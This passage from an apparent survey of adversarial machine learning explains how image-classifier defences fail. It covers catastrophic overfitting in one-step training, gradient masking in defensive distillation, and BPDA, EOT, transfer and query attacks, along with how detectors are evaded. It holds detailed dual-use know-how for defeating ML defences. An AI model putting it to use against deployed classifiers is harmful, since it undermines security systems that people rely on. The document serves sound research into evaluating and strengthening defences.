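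Pan also kept a running average of the parameters, which changes more slowly and was still robust at that point. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. The collapsed network did not have a lower training loss. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that a robust and a degenerate solution can have equally low training loss. Pan's measurements suggest that the two can also be connected by a path along which the loss barely changes, so training can drift from one to the other with nothing to reverse the change.

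Random wandering may not fully explain the collapse. Pan's remedy is to reset the parameters to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls by more than 8 points. This worked with a more elaborate training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, but it failed with plain FGSM. There the average eventually drifted along with the parameters, and one version of the remedy reset them 68 times in 100 epochs. Plain FGSM training seems to push the network steadily towards the collapse, possibly because the network learns a shortcut of the kind Zhao and colleagues describe.

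### How well the remedies work

Researchers tend to test their remedies with different networks, training schedules and data. Pan and Yao reimplemented over twenty methods and trained each three times under the same conditions, with a limit of 8/255. The table shows some of their results, along with results for Pan's later method. The accuracies were measured under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks that needs no tuning. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

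| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 33 min |
| FGSM from random points | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 43 min |
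| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 20.47 ± 0.11% | 63 min |
| PGD, with averaged parameters | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 117 min |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, and LIET removes information about the label from the training attack. On these three collections the best one-step methods now match multi-step training in about half the time or less. This is a real improvement on plain FGSM training, which can end with zero accuracy under attack, but the resulting networks still misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images when attacked.

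The figures for plain FGSM overstate how well the method works, because Pan and Yao kept the version of the network from each run that had the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, usually one from before any collapse. The standard deviations are a better guide to the risk. ELLE, a relative of GradAlign that needs less compute and encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points, so its average is a poor predictor of any single run.

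Good results on one dataset also transfer poorly to others. NuAT was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and among the worst on the two harder datasets. Teymourian and colleagues tested several remedies on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, without retuning them. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM, which starts from stronger random noise, kept 1.90% accuracy, AAER, which penalises abnormal training examples, kept 1.89%, and SORA kept 35.54%. Tuning the older methods did not solve the problem. Either no setting did well on PathMNIST, or the setting that did greatly reduced accuracy on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. The differences were smaller on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where N-FGSM kept 15.52%, AAER 17.18% and SORA 18.56%.

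Pan saw no collapse in four CIFAR-10 runs with resets, whereas the same method without them collapsed in two of four. But by Pan's calculation, four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Checking with PGD during training also misses some failures, especially when the check is weak. In one collapse, accuracy under a 3-step attack rose to 86% while a 10-step attack was defeating the network. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept a high score against 10-step PGD on the held-out images while its robustness on the test images disappeared.

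## Defences that only block the attack's search

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss to choose every step. One-step training can distort that gradient accidentally, but some defences deliberately include a component that makes it zero, random or wrong. The attack then fails, but the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who searches for them with another method can often fool the classifier about as easily as an undefended one.

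### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that had this effect, although they meant it to do something else. They adapted distillation, a way of compressing a large network by training a small one to copy its probabilities, but kept both networks the same size. The method uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

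$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}.$$

An ordinary softmax has $T = 1$, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the correct labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, at the same temperature.
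4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues hoped the softer labels would keep the network from fitting its training images too tightly, so that small changes to the input would change its output less. They tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign that the network was less sensitive to its input.

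They argued mathematically that, for fixed logits, the derivative of every probability shrinks as $T$ rises. They expected the lower sensitivity to persist after the temperature went back to 1, but admitted that this needed further analysis. But training does not keep the logits fixed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner pointed out that a network trained at temperature $T$ can cancel the division by making its logits about $T$ times larger. At $T = 100$, they found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 in an ordinary network.

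The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why this stops an attack:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x Z_i(x),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose that in an ordinary ten-class network the correct logit leads each of the others by 5. Every wrong class then has a probability of about 0.6%, and the gradient is small but usable. If distillation makes the lead 500, each wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that a 32-bit floating-point value can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds these probabilities to 0 and the correct one to 1. Every factor $p_i - y_i$ is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient. FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged.

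But dividing all the logits by 100 does not change which is largest. The distilled network therefore assigns each image the same class at $T = 1$ as at $T = 100$, so step 4 cannot have removed any adversarial examples.

Carlini and Wagner put the division by $T$ back and made two smaller changes to the same few-pixel attack. It then succeeded against the distilled network on 96.4% of digit images, changing 36 pixels on average. The modified attack, which they had tuned for the distilled network, succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network.

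Their later attack, described in the background section, needs no such correction because its function $f$ compares logits directly and never uses the softmax. Carlini and Wagner reported that it fooled distilled networks on every image they tried, for both digits and CIFAR-10. Distillation did force the attacker to make somewhat larger changes. On CIFAR-10 their average $L_2$ size rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers is still less than three brightness steps each.

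The temperature experiment is perhaps the clearest evidence. On digits, the few-pixel attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$. But when Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own $L_2$ attack, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed to fool the classifier. They could not explain why FGSM kept failing even after they divided the logits by $T$.

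### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for the same weakness in newer defences. They called masking "obfuscated gradients" when it came from a defence's design rather than being learned by the network. They described three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way round each.

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is incorrect, often because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to a one.

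The remedy is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but computes the gradient as though a smooth function stood in place of the awkward step. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaces each sudden jump. Many other defences clean up the image with some function $g$ before a classifier $f$ receives it. Cleaning changes a picture only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

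$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This works because the attacker needs only the direction in which the loss rises over a distance comparable to $\varepsilon$, not the exact slope at a point. A staircase is flat almost everywhere but climbs as far as a ramp laid over it. Each update is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more updates. The attacker must still use the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became far weaker or failed completely, presumably because they were then attacking a different classifier.

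A stochastic gradient comes from a defence that makes random choices each time it runs. One such defence resizes a photograph to a random size and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. A gradient computed for one combination may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker should instead raise the average loss over the random transformations $t$, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

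$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(\theta, t(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x L(\theta, t(x), y)\right].$$

This technique, called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), needs only a modest number of gradient samples. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient has the right sign 58% of the time, the average of ten does 74% of the time, and the average of a hundred does about 98% of the time.

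The designers of the resizing defence had attacked it with a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Random choice helped the defender in the background section's made-up game because neither attack beat both defences, whereas here one altered photograph beats nearly all the random versions.

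Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a long computation before classifying. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a model of what natural images look like to rebuild the input piece by piece. Differentiating through such a computation means multiplying the derivatives of all its steps. If each of 1,000 steps contributed a factor of 0.9, the product would be about $10^{-46}$, too small to use, and with factors of 1.1 it would be about $10^{41}$, too large. An attacker can avoid this by searching over a different variable $z$, with $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is chosen to produce only images that the long computation leaves unchanged. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through that computation. PixelDefend didn't require this change of variable, because BPDA was enough to attack it.

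Newer cleaning methods have the same difficulty. DiffPure removes perturbations with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into images over dozens of steps. According to *ADBM* (2024), computing the full gradient took too much memory, so DiffPure's designers tested it with an approximate gradient that later researchers found to be flawed. But some cleaning methods seem to do more than hide gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) compared defences that compress and then reconstruct an image. Hyperprior failed under adaptive attacks, while two defences that produce more realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy. For one of those two, the attack using true gradients was usually the strongest or close to it, whereas hiding gradients would have weakened that attack.

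### The ICLR 2018 defences

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences except those with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. Each attack stayed within the perturbation set the defence's designers had chosen.

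| Defence | Images | Limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.005 ($L_2$, normalised) | 0% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
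| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 0.005 ($L_2$, normalised) | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($L_\infty$) | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report completely circumventing six of these and partly circumventing the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. They showed that this network can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version only approximates the closest image, and its errors caused more than half of the attacks to fail.

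Neither form of adversarial training in the table showed signs of obfuscated gradients, and both were as robust as their designers had claimed. The claim for cascade training was modest because its designers had already tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD training kept 47% accuracy, for reasons covered in the later section on what protection carries over.

Combining a masking defence with adversarial training can leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding was combined with training on adversarial examples, generated by the defence's own attack on the encoded pixels, and had a reported accuracy of 80%. But the network had learned to resist a weak search, as with FGSM training, and BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below that of PGD training without any encoding.

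Athalye and colleagues argue that making attacks slower or harder to program does not make a classifier more robust, even if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. That seems right for an attacker who has a computer and can wait, and most of these attacks needed only a few extra gradients per step.

### Attacks that need no gradient from the target

BPDA and EOT recover a usable gradient, but an attacker can also do without the target's gradient by transferring adversarial examples from a substitute network. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger version of this attack, in which the attacker replaces the original training labels with labels from the target and trains the substitute on them, so that it copies the target more closely.

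Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation by transferring adversarial images from an ordinary network. They made digit images that fooled the ordinary network, raising the attack's confidence margin $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 40$, all of the images also fooled the distilled network. A margin of only $\kappa \approx 20$ was enough for all of them to fool another ordinary network.

A query attack works on the target itself but uses only its answers. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the slope for each pixel value by nudging it up and down and comparing the losses:

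$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th number and $h$ is small. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 6,144 queries per gradient, so practical attacks such as SPSA save queries by changing all the numbers at once in random directions. If the target returns only a class, the attacker can take an image that the target already misclassifies, move it towards the original, and find by repeated halving where the answer changes. Probing around that point shows which way the boundary between the classes runs, and the attacker can follow it to a closer adversarial example.

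Query attacks can also fail against masking, so a defence that survives them may still rely on it. Mahmood and colleagues note that some forms of masking neutralise score-based attacks. Defensive distillation is probably an example, because an attack can't measure a difference between two probabilities that both round to 1. Attacks that use only the predicted class would avoid that problem, but they perform poorly against randomised classifiers, and adding a little random noise to the input may be enough to stop them.

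If a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack on the same perturbation set, something is wrong with the white-box attack. An attacker with the parameters can ignore them and do what the black-box attacker does, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any black-box one. A classifier using thermometer encoding and adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images transferred from another network. At least 13% of the test images therefore had adversarial examples that the white-box attack had missed. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD was, as expected, far more accurate under transfer than under the white-box attack.

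Mahmood and colleagues ran transfer attacks against nine defences published from 2018 onwards. Seven of them improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

The choice of substitute matters a lot. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. For the transfer experiment, they used four small designs as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, including both the adversarially and ordinarily trained versions of each. They made 2,000 adversarial photographs on each substitute with a limit of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

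| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained substitutes produced the stronger attacks against both kinds of target. Testing a hardened network only with attack images made on ordinary networks would have shown 48% accuracy, when an attack could have lowered it to 13%. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine texture and more on features that many networks share, such as an ostrich's head and legs. They base this on maps of which pixels influence the output, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

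The low figure of 13% is also partly due to the set-up. The networks had trained with a limit of 2/255, an eighth of the limit used in the attack, so they could not be expected to resist it. The result also seems to contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who found that a network hardened with one-step examples produced weaker transfer attacks than an ordinary one. This may be because their network had masked its gradients, while the networks of Awad and colleagues had some real robustness. One of the latter, DenseNet121, still classified 33% of photographs correctly under 20-step PGD at 2/255. If so, a robust network makes a good substitute for crafting transfer attacks, but a masked one does not.

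### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. The iterated attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit the attacker could swap in a picture of something else, so every attack should succeed.
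- Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate, even though it allows every change that the smaller limit did.

The third sign appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read ballots. One iterated attack left a network with 16% accuracy even with a perturbation limit of 255/255, which allows any image. Attacks using the cross-entropy loss were failing on that type of network, so the next step was to refine the attack rather than credit the network with robustness.

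Researchers soon began to use the list of five signs as a test, which a defence passed if it showed none of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how strong the noise should be, shows none of the signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without it on a hundred ImageNet classes, using adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under 10-step PGD, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy and one with noise kept 60.60%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step of the attack, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made it less robust than the network without noise.

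The defence probably passed the checks because the noise weakens the gradient without destroying it. More steps and larger limits still help the attacker, and each comparison on the list gives the expected result. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks, but acknowledge that this may still miss some cases.

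*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtering the image, uses a different check. It compares the computed gradient with the actual change in loss over very small steps in ten random directions. The two agreed closely, and *DRIFT* concludes that the gradients are informative. Such agreement helps to rule out a gradient that is zero or miscalculated, but it cannot rule out one that is correct and misleading. In the worked example on FGSM, for instance, the slope at the original image is correct but leads away from the adversarial example.

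Inspecting a defence's components is also not enough to rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a network whose parts are all differentiable. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, no single procedure yet detects masking in both deterministic and random defences, let alone in AI systems that combine text with images or act as agents.

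### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that looked promising for a reason unrelated to the checklist. When someone starts from a blank image and changes it without limit until the network classifies it as a cat, the image develops recognisable cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, and this result also suggested that an attacker could follow the network's gradients.

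The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds random noise to each. It then takes class scores from several layers of the network, not just the last, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps any one layer from deciding the outcome. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest remaining score for each class.

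In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack again. The attack found one for only 60% of images. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, but became much smoother when they held the random choices constant.

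They then built up a stronger attack in stages, testing 100 images with a limit of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

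The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, building adversarial examples against that version, and transferring them to the real defence. CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, and a small change to the image can switch which layer that is, so its gradient is a poor guide for finding adversarial examples. A plain average has no such jumps. A combination of a transfer attack and EOT broke the defence, using techniques that were all at least six years old.

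The first version of this evaluation let changes to an image exceed the allowed limit, because it ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that some changes reached 160/255, twenty times the limit, and argued that the defence keeps some robustness against attacks that stay within it. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and now save the finished images and check them with a separate program. Counting an image as misclassified if either of two attacks succeeds, the corrected accuracy is 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. That is more than an undefended network would probably keep, but far below the 61.8% and 47.9% that AutoAttack had indicated.

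## Detectors trained to recognise a known attack

Detecting that someone has altered an image looks easier than classifying it correctly despite the change, because a detector can refuse to answer without working out what the original image was. Around 2017 several groups built detectors on this idea. A detector scores each input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. A more lenient threshold lowers both rates.

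Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. They hoped that detecting this difference would end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. But even if such a difference always exists, a detector trained on one attack may instead learn a difference specific to that attack.

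### An extra class or a second network

Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier one more class, labelled "adversarial":

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Attack it on its own training images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, giving clean images their correct labels and putting every altered image in the extra class.

They trained one such network on handwritten digits altered by FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.275$. It rejected 99.9% of new FGSM images of about that strength and wrongly rejected around 0.5% of clean digits. FGSM was an easy test, though, because it only tries to raise the loss for the correct class. A step that moves the image into the "adversarial" class does raise that loss, but the network then rejects the image and the attack fails.

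Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones. Such a detector can be placed in front of an existing system. Its accuracy was about 99% or higher on digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers.

Gong and colleagues also took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again to fool the detector. The detector still rejected all of them, and they concluded that it was robust to such attacks. But when they altered clean images to fool the detector, it rejected nearly all of those too. The detector had probably learned to recognise the pattern left by a gradient-sign step, and a second step only added more of that pattern.

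### Traces of one attack

Other results in the same two papers fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, Gong and colleagues trained a detector on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.03$. It rejected 99.97% of new images at that strength and every image at 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.01 it rejected only 0.3%, so an attacker could get past it by changing the image less.

Attackers could also evade a detector by changing the attack. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on FGSM did poorly on images made with JSMA, the few-pixel attack that Papernot's group had used to test defensive distillation. A detector trained on JSMA also did poorly on FGSM images, while one trained on both attacks did well on both. Grosse and colleagues found the failure in one direction only. Their network trained on JSMA rejected 96.6% of FGSM images at $\varepsilon = 0.275$, but the one trained on FGSM rejected only 9.63%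 of JSMA images and misclassified the rest.

Sometimes the trace comes from the dataset. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel that worked well on the MNIST digits. The detector broke each image down into statistical components and found that adversarial images made unusual use of the least important ones. Those components were mostly pixels at the border, which is almost always pure black in MNIST, and attacks made it very slightly lighter. An attacker can avoid leaving this trace by not changing the border. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

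### Ten detectors and three attackers

That detector was one of ten, from seven papers, that Carlini and Wagner tested. Three used an additional network or class, three used statistical components, two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network. Each detector faced up to three attackers:

- One with zero knowledge, who attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
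- One with perfect knowledge, who has the detector and all its parameters.
- One with limited knowledge, who knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

All three used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen mistake. Carlini and Wagner retrained the detectors of Grosse and Gong on examples from this attack, so it was not new to either detector. The table gives some of the results, with the size of the change measured in $L_2$.

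| Detector | Images | Caught with zero knowledge | Average change, no detector | Average change, perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Randomly switching off neurons | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
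| Randomly switching off neurons | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The attacker with perfect knowledge evaded the extra class every time and needed a change only 10% larger. Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave very little protection. The attacker with limited knowledge trained a similar network on separate data and transferred the examples, which worked 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no detector.

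On CIFAR-10, the Grosse and Gong detectors failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. They caught 70% of the adversarial images only by also rejecting 40% of the clean ones. Neither Grosse nor Gong had claimed their design would work against this attack on CIFAR-10. The network that reads inner layers, however, was built for that dataset. It caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images there, but far fewer once the attack changed.

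Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compares whole sets of images. It needed only 50 digits to detect FGSM, but it failed to detect the Carlini-Wagner attack with 100 digits or with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Another detector measured how typical an image's activations were in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

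Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote conceding that attacks of this kind defeat their method, though at a higher cost in computing.

### Why the detector is open to the same search

A classifier with ten classes and a detector together make a system with eleven possible answers, the eleventh being "rejected". That system is itself a classifier, and an attacker can search it for mistakes in the usual way. Carlini and Wagner wrote it as a single function. Let $M(x)$ be the classifier's highest logit, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's output, positive if it judges the image adversarial. The combined function $G$ keeps the logits of the $N$ ordinary classes unchanged and adds one more score, for rejection:

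$$G_{\text{reject}}(x) = M(x)\,\big(1 + Z_D(x)\big).$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. If the detector outputs 0.5, the extra class scores 15, and the system rejects the image. If the detector outputs −0.5, the extra class scores 5, and the system keeps the classifier's answer. An attack on $G$ that targets one of the first $N$ classes therefore has to both fool the classifier and get past the detector, and it still follows a single gradient to do so.

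Training the detector doesn't prevent this, for much the same reason that training on FGSM failed. The detector learns to reject the kind of images the old attack produces, and the new search covers other parts of the perturbation set.

The attacker still has to choose the objective well. The detector that randomly switches off neurons classifies an image many times and rejects it if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner put it into a function like $G$, it still caught 60% of their examples. They then changed the attack to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. Of the ten detectors, this was the only one they considered not completely broken, because it made the attacker's average change on CIFAR-10 about five times larger. They still judged that larger change, 1.1, imperceptible. Spread evenly over the image, it comes to about five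 brightness steps per colour value.

### Combining weak detectors

An attacker picks the adversarial examples that every detector misses, so adding detectors protects less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. If three detectors each miss 2% of adversarial examples and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 8 in a million. Security engineers often reason this way about layers of protection, but the calculation assumes that the examples arrive at random.

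He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors on CIFAR-10: Gong's, the one that reads inner layers, and the one that measures how typical an image looks. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. To attack the system, they put the highest of the three detector scores into $G$ as $Z_D$. The average change to an image rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, and was still invisible.

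A simplified calculation shows why the cost grows so slowly. Suppose that fooling the classifier takes a change of size 0.11, that satisfying each detector takes a further change of 0.08, and that these four changes are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the total is

$$\sqrt{0.11^2 + 3 \times 0.08^2} \approx 0.18.$$

The 0.08 is an invented figure, chosen to match the result. But under these assumptions, each new detector adds a term under a square root, and an image with 3,072 numbers has room for many changes at right angles. If satisfying one detector also helps satisfy another, the total change is smaller still. A combination would be much stronger only if satisfying one detector set off another.

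Images made to get past Gong's detector or the inner-layer network also got past the third detector more than 90% of the time, but images made to get past the third detector fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. So it is only partly true that examples that fool one detector often fool the others, which is how He and colleagues suggest their attack worked. The joint attack succeeded anyway because it needs only images that fool all three detectors, however rare they are among images made to fool one.

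He and colleagues also broke two combined defences whose parts were meant to complement each other. One used 21 classifiers for digits, most of them specialists in classes that FGSM tends to confuse, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of attack. He and colleagues found images on which the general classifier and every relevant specialist gave the same wrong answer. The change needed was 81% larger than for a single network. The other defence, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's answers on the original image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. On digits, beating the whole scheme took a change 23% larger than beating the colour reduction alone.

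### From detecting to classifying

These results leave open whether a better detector could succeed where classifiers have failed. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that if a robust detector exists, a robust classifier must exist too.

Take a classifier that may also reject. Call it robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct class or rejects. From this system one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

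1. Run the original system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, $x'$, and output the class it gives to $x'$.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, its answer is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

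$$d(x, x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within the distance at which the system is robust, and the system's class for it is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Step 2 may require searching an astronomical number of images, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently and reliably for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier or rule out good detectors. But the construction needs no new training data, and Tramèr pointed out that nobody knew how to make a classifier more robust just by letting it compute for longer on each image. The evidence suggested that robustness was limited by a lack of data, not computing time. A detector should therefore arouse suspicion if it implies a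 classifier far more robust than any known one, even if that classifier would be very slow.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for $L_2$ changes up to 2.9. That claim implies, by the theorem, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes up to 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr read their figures as claims about every attack. The theorem does not contradict the narrower claim that a detector catches the attacks it was tested on.

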